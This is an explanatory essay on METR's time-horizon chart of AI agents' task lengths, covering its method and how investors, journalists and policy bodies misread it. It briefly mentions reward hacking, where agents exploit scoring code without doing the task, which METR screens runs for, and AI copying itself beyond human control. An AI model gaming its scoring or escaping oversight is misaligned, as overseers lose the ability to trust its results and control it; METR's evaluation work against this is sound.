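# The METR time-horizon chart: how it spread and how it is misread

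## What the chart measures and how it is made

The METR time-horizon chart shows progress in artificial intelligence. Each point is one AI model. Its horizontal position is the model's release date, and its height is the time a skilled person needs for a software task that the model completes about half the time. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the chart in March 2025. In that version, task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

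METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI systems can do, largely to judge how dangerous they might become. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on the near-term risk that people lose control of advanced AI, on the capabilities that could lead to such a loss, and on automated monitoring of AI behaviour. The chart comes from the work on capabilities.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, where they tested 13 language models released between 2019 and early 2025. A language model by itself only produces text, so METR runs it inside a program called a scaffold, which carries out the model's commands on a computer and feeds back the results, repeating this until the model submits an answer. A model running in this loop is called an AI agent. The paper's central measure is the agent's 50% time horizon, or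 the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### Why METR measures in human time

Most AI benchmarks, or standard tests, report the percentage of questions a model gets right. That score means little outside the test, and it stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, which researchers call saturation. Benchmarks now saturate so quickly that no single one can compare OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with its o1, from 2024. Kwa and colleagues add that some benchmark designers pick questions because current models fail them, which distorts any comparison with people. Measuring tasks by how long they take people gives a scale that runs from seconds to months, although any particular set of tasks will still saturate eventually.

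METR also wanted to explain why the best models in early 2025 beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement accompanying the paper, suggests that agents mostly had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many steps together. If so, they should fail more often on longer tasks, and they did. Models of that time succeeded on almost all tasks that take people less than four minutes, but on fewer than one in ten of those that take more than about four hours.

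Safety was also a motive. An AI that can carry out long projects alone might also develop weapons alone, or copy itself beyond human control. Many AI developers have promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities, which requires a measure that still works as models improve.

Before METR, the researchers Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had made task length part of their forecasts of when AI would transform the world, and Richard Ngo had proposed rating AI systems by the time horizon over which they outperform most human experts. METR added data to the idea. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, call the link to an outside scale the key idea of the chart. They contrast the chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. That index can draw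 on far more tests, but its units have no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of a software engineer's time. This difference probably has a lot to do with how widely the chart spread.

### The tasks

The set of test tasks behind a version of the chart is its task suite. The original suite has 170 tasks from three collections:

- HCAST supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people between one minute and about 30 hours.
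- RE-Bench supplies seven research problems in machine learning, each meant to occupy an expert for about eight hours. In one of them, the agent receives a damaged language model and has to recover as much of its performance as possible.
- Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA, supplies 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks for the paper. METR's first measurements covered only models from 2023 and 2024, too short a period for a reliable trend, and older models failed everything that takes a person more than a minute. The SWAA tasks are very short, which let METR extend the record back to 2019. The task writers worked before seeing any AI attempt the tasks, so that they could not tune the difficulty to fit a result they expected.

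These examples from Kwa and colleagues give an idea of the range:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
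| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades much faster by writing custom code for graphics processors |

According to the paper, tasks begin to resemble parts of paid work when they take about one minute, and the shortest tasks that could be worthwhile projects on their own take about an hour.

Each task is self-contained, meaning that its instructions and files include nearly everything a competent outsider needs. Code scores the results automatically. Every task is known to be possible because at least one person has completed it. METR keeps most of the tasks private because their presence in training data would inflate models' scores.

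METR also counts a task as long only if it is a single task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new measurements, gives the example of 1,000 separate maths problems that take an hour each. METR would count these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

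### Timing people

A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person. METR used more than 800 of them, totaling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, had their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times.

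METR timed the short SWAA tasks differently because starting and stopping the clock in the usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. METR's own staff did these tasks in a web application that stopped the timer as soon as they chose an answer.

The length of a task is then the geometric mean of the times taken in the successful attempts. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three times multiplied together, which is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean suits completion times because they tend to differ by ratios, with one person taking two or three times as long as another, and because a single very slow attempt raises it less than it raises the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better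 than the ordinary average.

METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR excludes the failures on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early and moving on. Leaving out failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no successful attempt under test conditions and its researchers estimated the length themselves.

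METR sets the length of each RE-Bench task at eight hours because people had eight hours to get the best score they could. The pass mark is the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

### Running the agents

Each agent originally attempted each task about eight times, because a language model's behaviour varies from one run to the next; METR now uses six runs. The agent gets the same instructions and facilities as the people did. In the basic scaffold, it issues text commands and runs Python programs. GPT-2 could not hold enough text to work in the scaffold, so METR gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. That seems a safe assumption, because the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero on them.

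METR scores every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks are naturally pass-or-fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, and an agent that gets most of the way there still fails. This matters most on the hardest tasks, where the models of early 2025 often made partial progress that is not counted in the final figure.

In its current procedure, METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring code without doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR calculates a time horizon. Testing one model takes at least one to two weeks.

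### From results to a time horizon

METR now knows how long each task takes people and how often a given agent succeeds at it. Agents tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Across all the models in the paper, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. A logarithm measures ratios, so going from one minute to two is the same step as going from one hour to two.

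To summarise the slope for one agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. Its formula is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the length of the task in human time.
- p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds on a task of that length.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
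- b is the slope, a positive number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which rises by one each time a quantity doubles, and exp is the exponential function.

When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(0)), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm, while Nguyen and Fithian use base 2. The base changes the size of b but not the curve or the horizon.

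Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is 2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the agent should succeed on about 77% of attempts at 15-minute tasks. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the difference is −2 and the predicted success rate is 23%. For an eight-hour task it is 14%. So this agent would fail almost a quarter of the time on work that takes a person 15 minutes, but occasionally finish work that takes a person a full working day. Its predicted success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

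METR estimates h and b by finding the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the others, so METR reduces their weight. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of one divided by the square root of n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

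The approach borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. It is normally used to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR takes difficulty from the human timings and estimates only the agent's ability. It can therefore fit each model separately, so adding a new model does not move the points already on the chart.

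The method relies on the assumption that the time a task takes a human is a good proxy for its difficulty for an AI, at every task length. The curve fits the original data fairly well. The main flaw in the fit is a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the SWAA tasks stop and the HCAST tasks begin.

### From time horizons to a trend

METR plots each model's time horizon against the date the developer first announced the model. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The gap between one minute and two minutes is as tall as the gap between one hour and two hours. On a linear axis, the models from 2019 to 2022 would all lie flat along the bottom, because a few seconds are too small to see next to an hour.

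A straight line on such an axis means exponential growth, because the line rises by the same distance in each equal period, and the same distance always means multiplication by the same factor. If the horizon doubles in the first seven months, it doubles again in the next seven, whether it started at two seconds or at two hours. The doubling time is the calendar time that one doubling takes, and it is shorter when the line is steeper.

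Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR estimates each model's horizon without using release dates, which it adds only when it draws the graph. The method therefore does not force the points onto a line, and the exponential trend is something METR found in the data. In their own reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian dispute the estimates for individual models but do not challenge the trend.

GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-4, from 2023, has one of about five minutes on the original tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the longest horizon in the first version of the paper, at 59 minutes. METR added OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives o3 a horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks and 121 minutes on an enlarged set.

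The horizon grew from two seconds to 59 minutes in six years, a factor of nearly 1,800, or about eleven doublings. The paper's trend line, fitted to all the leading models, gives a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. This is the "seven months" quoted in later accounts of the chart. At that rate, the horizon grew a little more than threefold each year.

The part of the line before 2023 is based on just three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and almost entirely on tasks that take people less than a minute. Kwa and colleagues therefore re-estimated the trend using only models from 2023 to 2025 and leaving out the short tasks. They found a doubling time of 191 days, close to the figure for the whole period. They also thought progress may have sped up in 2024, but they had too few models to be sure.

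The paper then extrapolated the trend. It predicted that if the results held for real software work and the trend continued, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Both conditions appear in the paper's abstract with the prediction.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models' judgment lagged behind their coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

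## How the chart spread and what became of METR's warnings

By early 2026, the time-horizon chart had an audience far beyond AI research. A host of the technology podcast Latent Space called it probably the most quoted chart on Twitter and in investment decks. In *Against the METR graph*, a critical article for the newsletter Transformer, Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting screenshots of it. Witkin also cites Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who wrote that the chart introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

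METR published warnings with the chart from the start and added corrections as the audience grew. Most of the prominent retellings mentioned that the hours measure how long the tasks take people, but far fewer mentioned the 50% success rate or that the tasks were limited to software.

### March 2025: the first posts

METR announced the paper on 19 March 2025. In the announcement's opening summary, METR proposed measuring AI by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and reported that this length had doubled around every seven months over six years. It then predicted that in under a decade, agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

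This summary already left out the 50% success rate, and it used the word "software" only in the prediction. It also dropped the condition that the results hold for real software work, one of two that the paper's abstract attaches to the prediction.

Social media posts mostly left out the chart's limits. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, pointed out that the posts applied the findings to tasks in general, which the paper never claimed to do. None of the tweets he had seen mentioned that a trend in software might not extend to everything else a mind can do. He thought generalizing from software was especially risky because developers had probably been adding training data aimed at software benchmarks. METR did not publish its own study of other fields until July 2025, so people who posted the chart in March as a finding about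 AI in general had no METR data to support them.

The chart also reached forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, later called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### April 2025: o3 and a second doubling time

METR added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to its measurements on 16 April 2025, four weeks after the announcement. The later conference version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than two months before o3, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The conference version also adds "Software" to the title, so the restriction to software tasks is clear to anyone who reads it.

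The abstract kept the doubling time of about seven months but added that the trend may have sped up since 2024, so a second number also circulated. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, says METR's original report had suggested a doubling every three to five months from 2024 onwards. That estimate came from only six models, and the post describes it as pretty speculative. Joel Becker, a member of METR's technical staff, told Latent Space that some people had favoured a four-month doubling time from the beginning, while he had believed in seven months.

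The time horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. Retellings in 2026 used both doubling times, usually without explaining that the seven-month figure described the whole period since 2019 and the four-month figure only the most recent models.

A single new point was weak evidence for either. The jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 could be from 1.6-fold to twofold, depending on the version of the measurements.

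### December 2025: Claude Opus 4.5

The chart drew the most attention on social media when METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote the following month of having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

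Few people who shared the chart mentioned the interval. MIT Technology Review later described alarmed posts by Anthropic employees, who might be expected to know the limits of such a measurement better than most. The podcast Latent Space compared the chart's millions of impressions with the 69,000 views of corrections by the people who made it. The podcast gives no exact count for the chart, but two million impressions would be almost 30 times the number of views the corrections received.

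The alarm had some basis. One of the podcast's hosts credited METR with being the first to show how far Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of other models, before programmers found out over the New Year holiday. Becker agreed that it felt like a big step, and described very talented engineers who had been choosy about using AI for coding and now hardly wrote a line themselves. These are anecdotes, but they agree with the measurement. It was a mistake to read 4 hours 49 minutes as a precise figure, but it probably did reflect a much better model.

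The host also said the model had broken METR's trend line. Becker partly agreed, since the result was evidence against the seven-month trend. But a model can also land above the line because of which tasks of that length happen to be in the suite, and Becker said METR could not fully separate the two explanations. Becker thinks Twitter pays too much attention to single releases and that the trend over one to three years is more informative.

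### January and February 2026: METR's corrections

In January 2026, METR published a long note by Kwa, who still believed the core results but thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. The note starts with the misreading that a time horizon is how long an AI can work independently. It then covers the width of the error bars, the large differences between fields, the gap between test tasks and real work, and the idea that a model can take over any task shorter than its time horizon.

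Kwa also said that the most important numbers in the paper were the long-run slope, with one doubling every six to seven months, and the date when the trend would reach tasks that take a human a month, or 167 working hours. If the trend continues unchanged, that date is in 2030. Kwa considered the exact horizon of any particular model much less important, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. But in public discussion, each new release had become an event.

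Even this note could add to the confusion over speed. Kwa writes in the opening sentence that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. That is one doubling every three and a half months, about twice as fast as the long-run trend Kwa defends in the same note.

On 6 February 2026, METR opened a web page with its current measurements and a list of questions and answers. Several answers start with "No" and correct misreadings, including that the time horizon is how long AI agents can act autonomously and that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. METR also said that it lacks the capacity to test every release, and warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. By May, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. The highest point on the chart therefore shows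 the best model METR has measured, which may not be the best model available.

Grace Huckins covered the misreadings in MIT Technology Review the same month. Kwa told the magazine that he doubted the caveats would survive the hype. Sydney Von Arx, another member of METR's technical staff, thought people were reading too much into the chart but expected the trend to hold. METR's staff were worried about how people used the chart, but most of them still trusted its main result.

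### Investors

In January 2026, Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, published *2026*, an essay subtitled "This is AGI" that became an influential retelling for investors. Sequoia defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to figure things out, and said it had arrived in the form of agents that work for long periods. If there was one exponential curve to bet on, Sequoia wrote, it was the performance of these agents.

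Sequoia credited METR and correctly gave the doubling time as about seven months. It then extended the line and forecast that by 2028 agents would "work reliably" on tasks that take a human expert a day. It forecast a year of expert work for 2034 and a century for 2037.

This version kept the human experts but dropped the restriction to software. It also replaced the 50% success rate with "reliably", though an agent that fails half the time is not reliable in any ordinary sense.

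The dates suggest that Sequoia may have allowed for this without explaining it. The essay puts the current ability of agents at about 30 minutes. Reaching eight hours takes four doublings, which at seven months each would take 28 months, from January 2026 to May 2028. Starting from the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation reaches eight hours in the first half of 2026, so Sequoia may have used METR's much shorter 80% time horizon. If so, its forecast for a day's work was more cautious than the famous version of the chart, though an agent at its 80% horizon still fails one time in five.

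The essay also switches from human time to machine time. In one passage the hours are those of human experts, but the later line "your agents can probably work reliably for ~30 minutes" is about how long the agent runs. The 31 minutes in the essay's main example are also the agent's time, spent searching LinkedIn, YouTube and Twitter for someone to fill a job and then drafting an email to the best candidate. This recruiting task is unlike most of METR's tests.

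The step to a century has the least support. At 2,000 working hours a year, a century of work is 200,000 hours, and the longest tasks in METR's suite at the time took people about 30 hours. In a note from the same month, Kwa calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of even months or years. Most projects of that length require working with other people, and none of METR's tasks did. The paper's forecast stopped at a month. Sequoia did warn that present agents still fail, lose context and sometimes charge down the wrong path, but the warning has no effect on its dates.

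Finance journalists took up the chart soon afterwards. Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast invited Becker and METR's president, Chris Painter, onto an episode called *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* to discuss how METR measures models and what the results mean. The episode's description mentions a chart showing that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can do a task that would take a human nearly 12 hours, but it omits the model's odds of success.

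The 12-hour estimate was also much less certain than it sounds. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, but she wrote that her forecasts for AI software engineering in 2026, less than two months old, already looked much too conservative. This was a reasonable way to use the figure, because her median forecast had been a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and in February a model was already at half of that, with an interval that included 24.

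### The press, from February to May 2026

A Sky News report about Claude Opus 4.6, which the radio station Coast FM carried as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), shows that a general news outlet could explain the chart properly. But it starts poorly, by telling readers that, according to METR, AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR measures a doubling in the length of tasks, and Kwa's note warns that doubling the time horizon does not double how much work people can automate.

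The rest of the report is much better. The reporter explains that the measured tasks are software tasks, that a 50% success rate means failing as often as succeeding, and that even 80% would be far from enough for full automation in a company. He or she also covers the wide range of possible values for Claude Opus 4.6, quotes Becker saying that METR was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it was publishing, and raises the possibility that progress was slowing, since a few small changes to the tests might have changed the result. The reporter thought this worth knowing because markets were moving on small changes in AI assessments.

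The same report is evidence that METR's staff contributed to the excitement. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, one METR researcher wrote to old college friends that things were going to be "totally insane and chaotic", and posted the message on social media. Becker told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend, and that he wanted to communicate that the situation was serious. These personal views are sincere, and METR exists because its staff worry about such things, but people who hear remarks like these will probably not remember the chart's confidence interval.

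On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that had affected its time-horizon measurements. The error was in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Two days later, Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but an essay from 17 March still gave the February announcement's figure of more than 14 hours. The correction probably explains the difference, which would mean the essay repeated a figure METR had already withdrawn.

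That essay is Derek Thompson's *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026). Thompson, a journalist who writes about economics and technology, starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He proposes a version for social media, in which a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". He quotes Von Arx, who told MIT Technology Review that there are "a bunch of ways" people read too much into the graph. The first myth on his list is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

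Thompson spoke to METR's staff and read their explanations, but his introduction still shows how hard the chart is to summarise. He postpones explaining the vertical axis because "it's complicated", and says for now that it estimates how good a model is at "real human tasks", although METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work. He then reports that the best model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours, without giving a success rate. He gives the doubling time as three to four months. He concludes that AI will be more chaotic than sceptics believe and have less economic impact than most enthusiasts predict.

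By April, the measurements had a more basic problem, because the task suite was close to saturation. Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

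The earlier corrections, Kwa's note and the questions and answers, explained how to interpret the numbers. In this notice, METR told readers to stop relying on the highest ones. The notice also appeared with the interactive results, while each earlier correction was a page of text. METR could have given this warning sooner. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above 20 hours in December, and in January Kwa wrote that there were too few tasks longer than two hours to evaluate future models.

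### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the saturated suite in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the warning in the title of their update, writing that capabilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was now about 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit from May applied to the old tasks.

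The update came when interest in METR was high. Earlier that month, METR had published a heavily redacted study finding that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The study raised fears that AI would soon improve itself without people.

Some coverage misreported the doubling time in the original plot as four months. The original figure was about seven months, and four months lies well outside its confidence interval. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the four-month figure to the magazine. A second Newsroom America summary states it as fact, as does *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan.

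The mistake is understandable, because METR had mentioned a faster recent trend from the beginning, and by the spring of 2026 writers like Thompson were giving three to four months as the normal pace. But it hides the most important change. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, so the time horizon is doubling about twice as fast as in the original trend. A reader who thinks the original figure was four months would conclude that the pace has barely changed. Faisal, for example, reports that the exponential trend "has not broken", which is true but leaves out that it has become much steeper.

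The claim about a week of work is closer to METR's result but still too generous. Faisal credits The Information, a technology news site, for the statement that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A horizon of 27 hours is about two thirds of a 40-hour week. At the new pace, the horizon would reach 40 hours about two months later, so the claim may soon be right about length. The bigger problem is that it omits the success rate. "Can now finish" suggests that the model succeeds reliably, but METR's figure is the task length at which it fails half the time.

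In November, Newsroom America and Faisal made an important improvement on the first posts by putting the models' weakness at judgment in their headlines. The models had designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless and had done worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America also quoted an outside computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more open-ended tests and said much more work was needed.

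METR had warned since 2025 that its tasks were cleaner than real work, but few people repeated the warning. November seems to have been different because METR tested models on judgment and reported that they failed. Journalists can fit a failed test into a headline much more easily than a paragraph about limitations.

Critics still objected to how people extrapolated the trend. The day after the update, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research at OpenAI and Google.

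### How the design and METR's own wording contributed

The table compares descriptions of METR's measure and shows which parts people tend to leave out. Its entry for Odd Lots covers the sentence about Claude Opus 4.6, and its entry for Thompson and Faisal covers the opening of their article.

| Description | Human hours | 50% success | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's summary, March 2025 | Yes, in the prediction | No | Yes, in the prediction |
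| Sequoia Capital, January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Coast FM, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thompson, March 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Odd Lots, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Faisal, November 2026 | Yes | No | No |

This sample is small and leaves out social media, where the most careless versions probably are. Still, all five outside descriptions make clear that the hours refer to how long the tasks take people, but only the Sky News report on Coast FM's site gives the success rate.

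It is also easy to forget that the chart's hours measure how long tasks take people, because the chart gives an AI's ability in hours and the name "time horizon" does not mention people. Coding agents had also started to run for hours without help, and companies advertised these run times, which look like the hours on the chart. A host of Latent Space described people who say they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for five hours and compare this with the top of METR's chart, which was then also about five hours. But a five-hour run could produce work that would take a person far longer than five hours, or nothing useful.

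The other host asked why METR had not published a second chart showing how long the AIs themselves took. Becker answered that METR would first need to decide what counts as working productively, and that the chart of human time was closer to the first thing they tried and had the clear trend. METR adds in the FAQ on its page that an agent's speed depends heavily on the set-up and on which company runs the model. Becker thought the idea might be easier to explain if people imagined that the AI solved every task in zero minutes.

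The single line causes a different error by making AI ability look like one quantity, although Kwa writes that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. The line is also very straight, which tempts readers to extend it. Becker told Latent Space that the idea for the chart went back to a 2023 internal METR presentation. It included a sketch of scattered points rising over time, with something like autonomous or dangerous capabilities on the vertical axis. METR's real data later formed a much straighter line than the sketch. A reader who commented on Witkin's article thought that people cared far more about this straightness than about the exact hours on the axis. That fits Sequoia's essay, which follows the line to 2037 but says little about how METR gets its numbers.

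METR also makes its estimates look more precise than they are by giving horizons to the minute. It reported 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but "somewhere between two and 20 hours" would have better described what it knew. That range would have been hard to plot, though, and even harder to compare with the previous model.

Witkin goes further and accuses METR of misleading the public. He calls the wording of its first Twitter thread ridiculous and the summary of the announcement barely better. In his view, METR measures whether AI agents can sometimes complete artificial software tasks, with lengths based on too few people, and not the length of tasks they can complete. He argues that METR should have led with its results for the messier half of its tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and that a chart of those results would never have become so famous. METR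 did not comment on his article before publication.

The charge is partly right. The summary left out the success rate, and so did most retellings. The original title did not mention software, and neither did many of the early posts. METR listed the limits in the paper, so it could easily have put "half the time" and "software" into its first sentence. The page answering the common misreadings one by one came more than ten months after the announcement, when the chart was already in investors' presentations.

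But METR's wording does not explain the rest, since nothing METR published supports "reliably", a century of work by 2037 or an original doubling time of four months. Witkin himself credits METR with being open about how unrealistic its tasks are. His alternative headline would also have left out the main finding, because a success rate on one half of the tasks at one moment doesn't show how fast models are improving. METR also had a good reason to keep the chart simple. Becker describes its purpose as giving the public independent information about AI, and Kwa writes that METR chose its curve-fitting method partly because it is easy to understand.

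## How governments and policy bodies used the chart

Official bodies began citing METR's time horizons within a year of the chart's publication. The UK government's AI Security Institute did so in December 2025, the International AI Safety Report in February 2026 and a United Nations panel in July 2026. They used the trend mainly as evidence of how fast AI agents are improving. Their experts handled it more carefully than most investors and journalists, but their summaries and press material were less careful.

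The chart suits people with little time for technical detail. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox suggests that a policymaker who can follow only one indicator should arguably follow this one, and calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. A Philip Fox is among that report's core writers, so Fox may know this first-hand.

### The International AI Safety Report

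The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. It summarises research for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations.

Unlike most people who shared the chart, Bengio and colleagues chose the 80% version, which shows the length of software tasks that agents complete four times out of five. This was about 30 minutes by late 2025 and had been doubling about every seven months. In their opening list of developments, they write that agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, a word that fits an 80% success rate better than a 50% one.

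They then project that, if the trend continues, by 2027 agents will complete software tasks that take people several hours, and by 2030 tasks that take several days. The arithmetic is sound. Seven doublings turn 30 minutes into 64 hours, or eight working days, and at seven months per doubling, that growth would take from December 2025 to January 2030.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the 80% success rate in this forecast is probably too low for many professions to let an agent work alone. They add that METR's tasks lack features of real software work, such as incomplete information and limited resources, so the results may overstate progress. They also say it is unclear how far the gains will carry over to fields with less training data, where performance is harder to assess.

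Bengio and colleagues also cite the 50% figure, but as evidence of what AI still does badly. They write that the best systems succeed only half the time on software tasks of just over two hours and reach 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes, so they conclude that reliable automation of long or complex tasks is not yet feasible. Investors were using the same measurements to show how much AI could do. Both readings are defensible, because the time horizon was growing fast but was still short for anyone who needed dependable work.

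In the technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues write that models that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. That figure looks wrong, because METR's logistic curve, which passes through 50% at 2.5 hours and 80% at 25 minutes, is still at about 40% at four hours. The lower figure may come from raw results on a few long tasks, but it makes the models look worse than METR's method does.

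Bengio and colleagues give no confidence interval for METR's figures in these passages. They mostly discuss uncertainty about the future, and present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD. In one, progress stalls and AI can do tasks that take people hours, but not reliably. In another, progress continues and AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month.

The month-long tasks go beyond the data in two ways. They cover professional work on computers in general, while METR's trend is about software. METR's 50% trend also reaches roughly a month in 2030, but the 80% trend in the same chapter reaches only days. Still, Bengio and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion for policymakers. They think governments need plans for several outcomes because progress could stall or speed up.

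The press release was less careful about success rates. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), as carried by the Australian news agency AAP, states that AI can complete some software tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours", but that sentence gives no success rate. The report's opening list gives half an hour. Both figures are correct, because agents completed the longer tasks about half the time and the shorter ones about four times in five.

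### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 to inform policy without prescribing it. Members serve in a personal capacity. The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) described them as a foundation for a comprehensive report in 2027.

The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites "one study" for the finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If this continues, the panel writes, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The panel limits the finding to software and says its forecast depends on the trend continuing, but neither the summary nor the caption of its graph of METR's results mentions a success rate.

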